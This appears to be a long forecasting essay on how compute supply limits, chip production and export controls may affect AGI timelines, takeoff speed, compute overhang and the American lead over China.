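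Even with unlimited money, companies may not be able to get enough chips. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that by 2028 or 2029 the limit will be the supply of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and are made only by ASML. A gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips requires about two million passes through these machines. Each machine can do roughly 590,000 passes a year, so making a gigawatt of chips a year takes about three and a half machines. Patel expects about 700 machines to exist by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of chips a year if all of them were used for AI chips.

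That is an enormous amount of compute, but the percentage growth would be low. ASML makes about 70 machines a year and, by Patel's estimate, will make only a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even if it expands aggressively. Adding 100 machines to a stock of about 600 increases it by a sixth. 80,000 Hours thinks chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would grow by about 50% a year, whereas it now triples each year.

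Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that yearly compute growth will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, with capacity still rising from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Its starting figure is well above the 10 gigawatts that Epoch AI gave as a minimum, so its growth rates are probably more useful than its totals. Chip factories need skilled people as well as machines, and Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of these people will limit output up to 2034, though they still consider a large expansion plausible.

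Larger projects also take longer to build. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that investors would expand in stages, checking the returns from each before paying for the next, so longer construction times would slow the whole sequence. A company can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate a trillion-dollar cluster could be possible around 2030. With the longer lead times included, Epoch AI's estimate is about 2035.

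The case for a delay is more convincing than the estimate of its length. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each gives about 2032. Epoch AI gets to 2035 by letting the delays accumulate, but near the end of the same post its normal estimate is eight months per tenfold increase, not a year. Builders can also move faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

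The longer waits apply to a company's total compute, not to any one training run, so a company could keep training larger models for a year or two by giving training a bigger share of it. But companies gain little by making runs longer. Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI explained on a 2025 podcast that a long run delays the product, and that starting later lets a company use better chips and algorithms. Without longer runs, they expected training compute to grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year instead of 5.

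### How far a slowdown would delay AI

Slower growth in compute wouldn't delay every milestone equally. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the effect on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In their model the horizon depends on training compute and on how efficiently algorithms use it. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute too. Since both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies

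$$\text{growth rate of time horizon} = c \times \text{growth rate of compute}$$

where *c* is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same. More training compute raised the estimated horizon at a similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

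In one forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows after about 2028. Compared with the old trend, this delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that completes them 80% of the time by seven years.

These dates are outdated because they start from a horizon that doubled every seven months. According to 80,000 Hours, the horizon has doubled every four months since 2024, and by September 2026 AI could do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The table applies the formula to these newer figures, assuming that compute triples each year until January 2029 and then grows by 50% a year. That slowdown lengthens the horizon's doubling time from four months to about 11.

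| Task length, at 80% reliability | Compute keeps tripling | Growth slows in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | August 2028 | August 2028 |
| One year of work | late 2029 | early 2031 |
| Ten years of work | late 2030 | early 2034 |

*An illustration, counting a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000.*

If AI that can do month-long tasks is enough to automate AI research, the slowdown comes too late to matter. If AGI needs something much harder, the slowdown delays it by over three years, and by more the harder it is. The faster AI improves before 2029, the less the slowdown delays any particular milestone.

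The table also assumes that progress slows as soon as compute growth does. A commenter on Nesov's post expected a lag, because companies take time to learn how to use what they have already built. He thought that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032.

### The 2028 to 2032 window

80,000 Hours therefore expects that by about 2028–2032, either AI will have become useful enough to pay for its own growth and speed up AI research, or progress will slow and the yearly chance of AGI will fall substantially.

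The yearly chance of AGI would fall because each tenfold increase in compute would take longer. Suppose nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, and each tenfold increase has the same chance of being enough if the previous ones weren't. A tenfold increase takes about two years when compute triples every year, but nearly six when it grows by 50% a year. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each year before the slowdown, it would have slightly less than a 4% chance afterwards. If it hadn't arrived by the start of 2032, the median wait from then would be 18 years, compared with less than seven if the yearly chance had stayed at 10%.

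80,000 Hours' own estimates fall less steeply. It gives about 40% to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to its arrival after that but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a plateau lasting decades. It warns that these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day. If the first period ends with 2029, the chance is about 13% a year until then and 5% a year from 2030 through 2035. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, these figures still imply a 50% chance that it arrives before 2036, so missing the earliest dates doesn't by itself imply a delay of decades.

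The peak could also come before 2028. 80,000 Hours published these estimates before METR's November report on Anthropic. After that report, the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### Two forecasts with the same average

A forecaster who expects a five-year delay on average might mean that every possible arrival date is five years later, or that AGI will come either soon or much later. Suppose the original forecast gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030. Moving all of that probability to 2032–2035 makes the average date five years later. So does leaving half of it where it was and moving the other half ten years later, to 2037–2040.

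| Project, starting in January 2027 | Original forecast | Everything five years later | Half stays, half moves ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year emergency plan, useful only if AGI arrives by 2030 | 75% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Five-year project | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ten-year project | 0% | 0% | 50% |

*An illustration: the chance that each project finishes before AGI and is useful when it arrives.*

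If every date moves five years later, the funder should drop the emergency plan and choose the five-year project. Under the two-part forecast, the five-year project has no better chance than the ten-year one, so the funder should choose the ten-year project if the extra time makes it more valuable. The emergency plan is also worth keeping. It beats the five-year project if it would do at least a third more good when it succeeds.

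Real forecasts also give some probability to AGI arriving in the years in between. If 80,000 Hours' probabilities are spread evenly within each period, a project that ends in 2031 has about a 50% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, and one that ends in 2035 has a 30% chance. To be the better choice, the slower project has to do about 1.7 times as much good if it finishes in time. A war over Taiwan or a deep recession might postpone large training runs by several years, which would come closer to moving every date in the forecast later.

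The two-part forecast also shows why medians can be misleading. The median is 2030 if the early years hold 55% of the probability, and 2037 if they hold 45%. A forecaster who became only slightly less confident in an early arrival would move the median back seven years, and a funder who reacted to the median would change plans far more than the evidence justified.

An early peak also means that postponing slow work does less harm. In the simple calculation, the yearly chance of AGI is 10% through 2031 and slightly less than 4% afterwards. A ten-year project then has a 49% chance of finishing before AGI if it starts in 2027 and a 40% chance if it starts in 2032. If the yearly chance stayed at 10%, the same delay would cut the project's chance from 35% to 21%. So someone who expects an early peak has more reason to prepare for an early arrival first, provided they do start the slow work afterwards.

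### Whether growth could continue anyway

AI companies may earn enough to keep adding compute. According to 80,000 Hours, leading AI companies' annualized revenue is about $100 billion and has more than tripled each year for over four years. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $10 trillion around 2030, enough to afford even Nesov's $770 billion training system. Companies could also pay two or three times as much for electricity, since it is a small part of their costs. The leading developers don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, so their supply can grow faster than the total for some time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute was recently growing about fourfold a year.

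High revenue is a stronger objection to Nesov's argument than to Patel's. A gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion, and the ASML machines needed to make its chips cost $1.2 billion, so buyers could afford to pay ASML far more, but Patel still doubts that ASML's suppliers can expand quickly. Revenue also can't be relied on to prevent a long delay, because AI that earned $10 trillion a year would probably be close to AGI already. If AI remains poor at long, messy work, revenue will stall just when companies need it to pay for the next expansion. High revenue therefore makes an early arrival more likely but does little to shorten the delay if AI stops improving at such work.

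Better algorithms could partly make up for slower growth in compute. The compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen about tenfold every two years, but researchers need compute to find these improvements. The commenter who expected a lag guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its current rate. If that guess is right, better algorithms would delay the effects of a slowdown but not prevent them.

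Automated researchers might make algorithmic progress less dependent on compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits research, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In an appendix they add human researchers to the model, and automated ones could fill the same role. If research labour and experimental compute matter equally, and AI keeps labour growing at its old rate, the yearly chance of AGI in the simple calculation falls from 10% to a little over 5%, rather than to slightly less than 4%. The median wait is then between 12 and 13 years rather than 18. This may overstate the benefit of automation, because automated researchers also need compute. On the other hand, labour might grow much faster once AI supplies it, and progress could then speed up despite the shortage of chips.

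Researchers may also find a new method. 80,000 Hours notes that a new source of progress has appeared every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance, such as the transformer, about every ten. It expects at least one more by 2030. Discoveries have come this often partly because companies kept giving more people more compute to search with, so discoveries may become rarer when that growth slows. But a method that let AI learn from a few examples, or keep learning on the job, might need no more compute than companies already have. Because such a discovery could come in any year, the chance of AGI in the 2030s will probably fall less than compute growth does.

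## Whether a slower path makes the arrival gradual or sudden

If AGI depends on a missing method, and researchers find it in 2033 instead of 2027, companies will have far more chips to run it on, and AI could improve dramatically within weeks. A slower path to AGI would then end more suddenly than a fast one. But AGI may instead come late because every improvement is hard to make, in which case progress beyond AGI should be slow too. A later date may therefore add less preparation time than expected, because faster progress after AGI could offset some of the years gained before it.

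The arrival date and the speed of takeoff are separate questions. Someone can expect AGI in 2028 followed by decades of slow change, or AGI in 2045 followed by superintelligence within months. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that among people who aren't very worried about AI, many now expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the real world.

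A takeoff can also be both smooth and fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, which rises gradually at every point but is too steep to ski safely. Researcher Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and less than another year to become significantly superhuman. His forecast contains no sudden jump, but the whole takeoff would be over before a government that needs four years to pass and enforce a law could respond.

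### Harder improvements and slower feedback loops

In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor give two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AGI comes later. The simpler one is that if each improvement is difficult or expensive, AI takes longer both to reach AGI and to go beyond it.

Their other reason concerns three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips, and helping to produce more chips. A better algorithm can run on existing chips almost immediately, whereas a new chip design has to be manufactured, and large increases in production need new factories. MacAskill and Taylor expect companies to automate the faster loops first, so they think software would drive an intelligence explosion in 2027. If there has been no explosion by the 2040s, the software loop was probably too weak to cause one alone, and the eventual explosion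 is more likely to depend on chip production.

In the software loop, AI researchers find a more efficient algorithm, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find the next one. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If the stock of chips is fixed and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, the time needed for each doubling, compared with the one before, is

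$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

With *r* = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the previous one, and with *r* = 0.5 it takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take a total of about nine months with *r* = 2 and seven years with *r* = 0.5. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, estimates from past research suggest that *r* could be below one but has a good chance of being above one. In March 2025, after allowing for other limits on the loop, Davidson thought AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and might make as many as ten.

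A low *r* would make AGI arrive later and takeoff slower, so a late arrival is evidence of a slow takeoff. But the delay itself doesn't slow takeoff. A law postponing AGI, for example, wouldn't make the next algorithm harder to find, so this argument gives no reason to expect a slower takeoff in that case.

MacAskill and Taylor think a slower takeoff would help because institutions would get more warning of each problem and could use controlled AI workers to help solve it. A slower takeoff would also help safety techniques in which weaker, trusted models monitor stronger ones, since these work less well when abilities rise quickly.

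### How much compute could accumulate

An overhang is a stock of resources, usually compute, that isn't yet being used for AI progress and lets AI's abilities jump once someone finds a missing piece or lifts a restriction. The chips can already be in use, because a company can move them from serving customers to something more valuable. In his July review, Wiblin noted that many AI chips still run at full capacity six to eight years after they were made, so most of those bought in 2027 could still be useful in 2033.

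In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. Suppose this continues for three years from the start of 2027, and capacity then grows 1.5-fold a year for two more, as chip production becomes harder to expand. The increase by the start of 2032 is

$$2^{36/7} \times 1.5^2 \approx 35 \times 2.25 \approx 80$$

An algorithm discovered in 2032 could then run on about 80 times as much hardware as the same algorithm discovered in 2027. By the start of 2033 the figure would be about 120.

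The result depends on how fast capacity grows before the slowdown. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a range of 2.7- to 4.1-fold a year for the earlier estimate, which implies a 44- to 155-fold increase by 2032. If total capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year for the first three years, in line with recent quarterly additions, the increase by 2032 would be about 35-fold.

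Larger models would use some of the extra compute. Anthropic's Mythos model is rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as the company's previous generation. If each copy of the 2032 AI took five times as much compute to run, 80 times as much hardware would allow only 16 times as many copies. The company that made the discovery would also own only part of the world's chips, and might need months to turn the discovery into a working system. Even so, it could run many more AI researchers than it could have in 2027 and give them more compute for experiments, so a shortage of chips would be less likely to hold them back.

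Most of the increase in available hardware comes before the slowdown. Moving the discovery from 2027 to 2030 multiplies the hardware by about 35, but moving it from 2030 to 2033 multiplies it by only 3.4. Someone whose forecast shifts from 2031 to 2033 therefore has much less reason to worry about an added overhang than someone whose forecast shifts from 2027 to 2030.

### The cause of the delay

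Whether an overhang builds up depends on why AGI is late.

| Cause of delay | What happens in the meantime | Overhang |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce compute | Companies put new chips to use in better models as they get them | Small |
| A missing idea | Chips accumulate, because existing AI still earns money | Large |
| A halt on large training runs only | Chips accumulate, and research on algorithms may continue | Grows with the length of the halt |
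| A halt that also covers chip production and algorithms | Both stay roughly where they were | Small |

If AGI mainly requires more compute, a chip shortage slows both progress toward AGI and the takeoff that follows. If a missing idea causes the delay and investors keep paying for chips, takeoff is faster because companies have built up a surplus of computing power, or compute overhang, by the time the idea is found. But companies might buy fewer chips if AI stopped improving and revenue fell short, which would make the overhang smaller.

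A deliberate halt can make AGI's arrival either gradual or sudden. If governments banned large training runs for two years while chip capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, companies would have about six times as much compute when the ban ended. The ban would also delay AGI by less than its full length. For example, if chips and algorithms contribute equally to progress, and a six-month halt stops work on algorithms but not on chips, companies could quickly recover about three of those months once it ended. Governments could avoid most of this by also limiting chip production, though that would require a much larger agreement.

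A late arrival also makes it more likely that AGI needs a major new idea. In *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that anyone who expects a new paradigm to unlock general intelligence suddenly should also have long timelines, because new paradigms can take decades or centuries to find. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AGI needs a major new idea. They put the chance of AGI arriving before 2033 at 20% if it needs one and 70% if it doesn't. If 2033 comes without AGI, the chance that it needs a new idea rises to 53%.

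The other 47% would mostly be cases where present methods work but improvements are hard. By MacAskill and Taylor's argument, takeoff would be slow in those cases. On these invented numbers, a later date makes the speed of takeoff harder to predict but doesn't reliably reduce it.

### Altman's case for arriving early

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023) said many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short timeline and a slow takeoff. He expected an early AGI to make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang. A slower takeoff would then give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt.

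The fuller case for this view is that time during takeoff may be worth more than time before it, because researchers can study very powerful systems, regulators can respond to dangers they can see, and the public can get used to AI. If a month during takeoff is worth three months beforehand, bringing AGI forward by a year is worthwhile only if it lengthens takeoff by more than four months. Coordination also looked unusually feasible in 2023, when the leading companies were few, Western and mostly willing to acknowledge the risk. A long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, but supporters of Altman's view thought that combination was less likely.

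Some people doubted the argument after The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. In Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely noted that many people in AI safety expect more chips to both bring AGI forward and speed up takeoff. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the article debated whether making more chips now could slow takeoff by starting it sooner. One pointed out that starting earlier lengthens takeoff only if the end date is fixed, and more chips would probably bring the end forward too.

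People also understood "overhang" differently. In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of Altman's essay, one commenter thought a short timeline would leave a large overhang because companies could still buy far more compute than they were using. Another took Altman to mean that if everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The second scenario supports Altman's argument only if the alternative to fast development is a halt that doesn't affect chip production. Ten years of slower but continuous work would use much of the new compute as it became available.

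Other critics doubted that OpenAI would use an early start well. A commenter in the same discussion thought the release of ChatGPT had intensified the race between companies and so made coordination worse. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping until it gets final proof of a climate crisis, which never comes. This is a serious problem for Altman's argument, because using up the overhang early helps only if companies then slow down at the right moment.

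Altman's later writing put less weight on keeping takeoff slow. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the world was already past the "event horizon". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please!, describes the essay's forecast as several feedback loops running at once, in which AI improves research, research produces better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. If Altman is right, a later takeoff might be faster than MacAskill and Taylor expect, because by 2035 companies might have partly automated chip design and construction, and these loops could then speed up together with software.

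By 2026 some well-informed people expected AGI to come early and takeoff to be fast. Wiblin reports that in March the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who works on AI governance for the US government but was speaking for himself, said there were enough signs of a "relatively fast takeoff starting very soon". Wiblin also says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all want to build the capacity for a coordinated pause, in case later evidence shows it is needed. This approach keeps the part of Altman's argument about slowing down at the critical moment, but doesn't require anyone to hurry beforehand.

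### Whether progress has been smooth

Recent progress has mostly been smooth, though its pace has changed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines AI models' results on 40 benchmarks. According to Wiblin, it rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. He notes that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration. Reasoning models are a useful test of the missing-idea theory because they were a new method that did speed up progress. Abilities improved faster after they appeared, but didn't jump far ahead overnight.

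Progress was less smooth with Mythos, which made about six months' progress in three on Anthropic's own index. Wiblin thinks the model's size may explain the jump, because Anthropic seems to have trained such a large model earlier than past trends would have predicted. If so, Mythos released a small overhang, as Anthropic used compute it had accumulated and moved three months ahead of its trend.

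Wiblin expects similar jumps every year or two, whenever companies have enough chips for another much larger model. Slower compute growth would make these jumps less frequent. A fivefold increase in compute takes about a year and a half when compute triples each year, but about four years when it grows by 50% a year. Jumps equal to three months of progress wouldn't change most plans, but they show that ability can rise in steps even when the chip supply grows smoothly. METR's November report suggests that a lasting acceleration is still possible too.

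Another overhang already exists in how companies use their models. AI costs only about 3% as much as a person on METR's tasks, so a company could let it think roughly 30 times longer about an important problem before it cost as much as a person. Wiblin expects only a one-off improvement from this, and not always a large one, because thinking longer about the same problem has diminishing returns.

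Smooth progress can also feel sudden to the people who use AI. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such projects, but one that is right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. Something like this probably explains the sudden enthusiasm for Claude Code in December 2025. According to Wiblin, AI's mistakes had by then become rare enough that delegating a clearly specified task was faster than doing it yourself.

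### How fast AI spreads

A gradual path helps society most if people get to use each generation of AI before the next arrives. MacAskill and Taylor think that if AGI arrives in 2035, wider use of AI beforehand could improve government decisions and biological defences. It could also spread misinformation and help more people make biological weapons. They weakly expect the benefits to outweigh the harms.

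Consumers adopt AI quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman discussed why new abilities might reach users within a year or two, or even months. Many people already have ChatGPT on their phones, so OpenAI can deliver a new ability by adding it to the app. AI can also help people integrate that ability into their work.

Spending suggests that businesses have also been quick to adopt AI. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700%, or eightfold, in the first half of 2026. That matches the growth of METR's time horizon, which doubles every four months. The two figures measure very different things, but they show no sign that paid use is falling behind ability. The rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December and July, even though the supply of compute was tripling each year.

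AI use is less even across professions. Epoch AI found in October that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. That is a lot for such a new technology, and some authors probably use AI without mentioning it. MacAskill and Taylor expect that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, AI adoption will still be fairly limited in governments and in industries other than software. These institutions have the most to gain from a few more years.

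Fast adoption doesn't help people prepare for models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's staff used Mythos heavily in their own research while they were improving it, and the most powerful systems may stay inside companies for longer as the risks grow. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, a three-month gap between internal use and release means that public models can complete tasks about 60% as long as the best internal models can. With a one-year gap, that would fall to about an eighth, so a takeoff that looked gradual to employees could still surprise everyone else.

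## Whether later AGI means a smaller American lead over China

If AGI arrives in 2032 instead of 2027, China will have had five more years to catch up with the United States. A smaller lead would leave American companies less room to slow down as AGI gets close, which safety plans like Hobbhahn's call for.

The size of the American lead over China depends on what is measured. In late 2026, China's best models were about half a year behind the best American ones. China had perhaps a seventh as much compute as the United States. Its AI chips were three to four years behind Nvidia's, and it made far fewer of them.

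### Models

Epoch AI put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a lag of about 6.5 months, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews). Such a lag usually means the time since American models first reached the same ability. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model 6.5 months behind can complete tasks about a third as long as the leading model can.

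The lag in months is a better guide to how long a lead would last than the percentage gap in scores, which depends on the choice of tests. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. A month later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 28% below the best American model's 65. Easy tests show smaller gaps because all the good models score near the top.

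Estimates for open models also may not show how far behind China is. In September Mozilla judged that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, were three to six months behind the best models. People often apply this figure to China because the strongest open models are Chinese. But Chinese companies keep some models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen 4, so China's best model could be better than the best open one. American companies also use unreleased models internally, so their true lead could be longer than public comparisons suggest. Tom's Hardware estimates that China may fall nine months behind, assuming American companies stop Chinese ones from copying their models, but it gives no method for the estimate.

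The gap hasn't closed as some people expected. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, while Recorded Future (2025), a security research company, put the lag at three to six months. The later estimates of six to seven months give no sign that the lag is shrinking, though they don't prove that it has grown, because they use different methods.

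### Compute

Epoch AI used customs records and chip production data to estimate where new AI compute went. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports that the United States received about 72% of the compute supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%. China received 18% of the chips, but its chips were weaker on average. The American share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

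China's total is harder to estimate because some of it is smuggled or rented abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted every known source of chips and estimated the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s. A colleague's estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, was nearly the same. The Institute for Progress later estimated 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips making up about 65% of the 2027 figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 for chips smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

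Chinese officials use broader counts. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reported that the engineer Wu Hequan put China's share of global computing capacity at 21% and the United States' at 46%, and expected China's to reach 30% by 2030. This measure probably includes much ordinary computing. For AI alone, 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* reports official figures showing that China's capacity grew 146% in the year to September 2026, to about 2.5 times its earlier level. The world's AI capacity tripled during 2025, so even that growth may not have raised China's share.

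According to the Institute for Progress, the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. If China's compute triples every year, it would need two and a half years to reach the current American level, yet Chinese models are only about half a year behind American ones. Chinese developers must be making up most of the difference in other ways, such as using efficient algorithms and learning from American models.

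### Chip production

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with that of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output of computing power would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

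The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC also has trouble manufacturing the processors. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a think-tank estimate that only 26% of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC.

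Satellite images give some independent evidence of how this affects data centres. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to work out how much electricity it could use, and inferred the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the result at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

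### Whether the gap narrows with time

The case for China catching up starts with how quickly it is adding generating capacity and AI chips. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, ten times as much as the United States, and argues that China would have almost every other advantage if it solved its chip shortage. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* estimates that Chinese companies will ship 2.1 million advanced AI chips in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

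But Nvidia is also improving. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same two years. Multiplying the two advantages gives a gap of about 220-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028 for chips that use Chinese memory, so Huawei would roughly halve the gap but still be far behind. In chip quality, Epoch AI sees Huawei's lag of three to four years lasting through the rest of the decade, partly because China probably won't have its own advanced chip-printing machines before 2030.

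Electricity matters less while chips are scarce. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that extra electricity can help China run less efficient chips but can't replace the chips it lacks. She makes similar points about talent and data. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, and Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones. Chinese and American developers also train mostly on the same public text. These points are convincing for the next few years, but much less so for the late 2030s, when China may have enough chips to use its extra electricity.

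The date of parity depends heavily on what happens if American compute growth slows around 2029. If the United States then has *R* times as much compute as China, and yearly growth factors are *g*<sub>A</sub> in America and *g*<sub>C</sub> in China, China catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln(g_C/g_A)}$$

years. Take a 16-fold American advantage and American growth of 1.5-fold a year. If China's compute grows 1.9-fold a year, about the rate in the Institute for Progress forecast, it catches up after almost 12 years, around 2041. At 2.5-fold, it needs between five and six years and catches up around 2034. If the same shortages slow China to 1.5-fold, it never does. China would also have to sustain the faster rates largely with its own chips, which makes parity by 2031 very unlikely.

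American and Chinese models could converge sooner than the two countries' compute because ideas spread. The scenario *AI 2027* had China three to six months behind through 2028. Its follow-up, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, explains that companies constantly learn from each other's papers, products and former employees. They can also learn through distillation, in which a developer queries a stronger model many times and trains its own model on the answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers often do this legitimately with their own models, and uses "adversarial distillation" to mean doing it at scale through unauthorised access. Copying helps a country stay close behind more than it helps it overtake, because the leader's newest methods are the last to become available.

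### Export controls on different dates

In 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese companies have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and illicit distillation. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the compute figures support the claim that China is short of chips.

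Recent tightening shows how quickly chip controls can have an effect. In late 2026 the Commerce Department made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's best chips abroad. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent expects slower training and delayed updates, and that smaller companies such as DeepSeek are worse off because they have no other profitable business. The Institute for Progress had expected rented chips to supply 2.8 million of China's 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Losing them all would cut the total by nearly a third, or about seven months of growth at the forecast rate. The loss will probably be smaller because middlemen may find chips to rent in Japan or Kazakhstan.

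A seven-month setback could matter a great deal if AGI arrived at the end of 2027, because China would have had little time to respond. By 2033, China could have replaced the lost chips with its own. The export controls also give Chinese buyers a reason to support domestic suppliers whose products are still inferior. UBS, a bank, thinks these suppliers could provide nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. China could still have too few chips to equal the United States, but Washington would be able to cut off less of China's supply.

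China may have taken this path anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how Washington reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026. Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the chip to encourage companies to buy Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* adds that Beijing told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. A government that expected AGI next year would be unlikely to turn down chips, so Beijing seems to be planning for a longer contest. Relaxing American controls may therefore not make China abandon its own chip industry.

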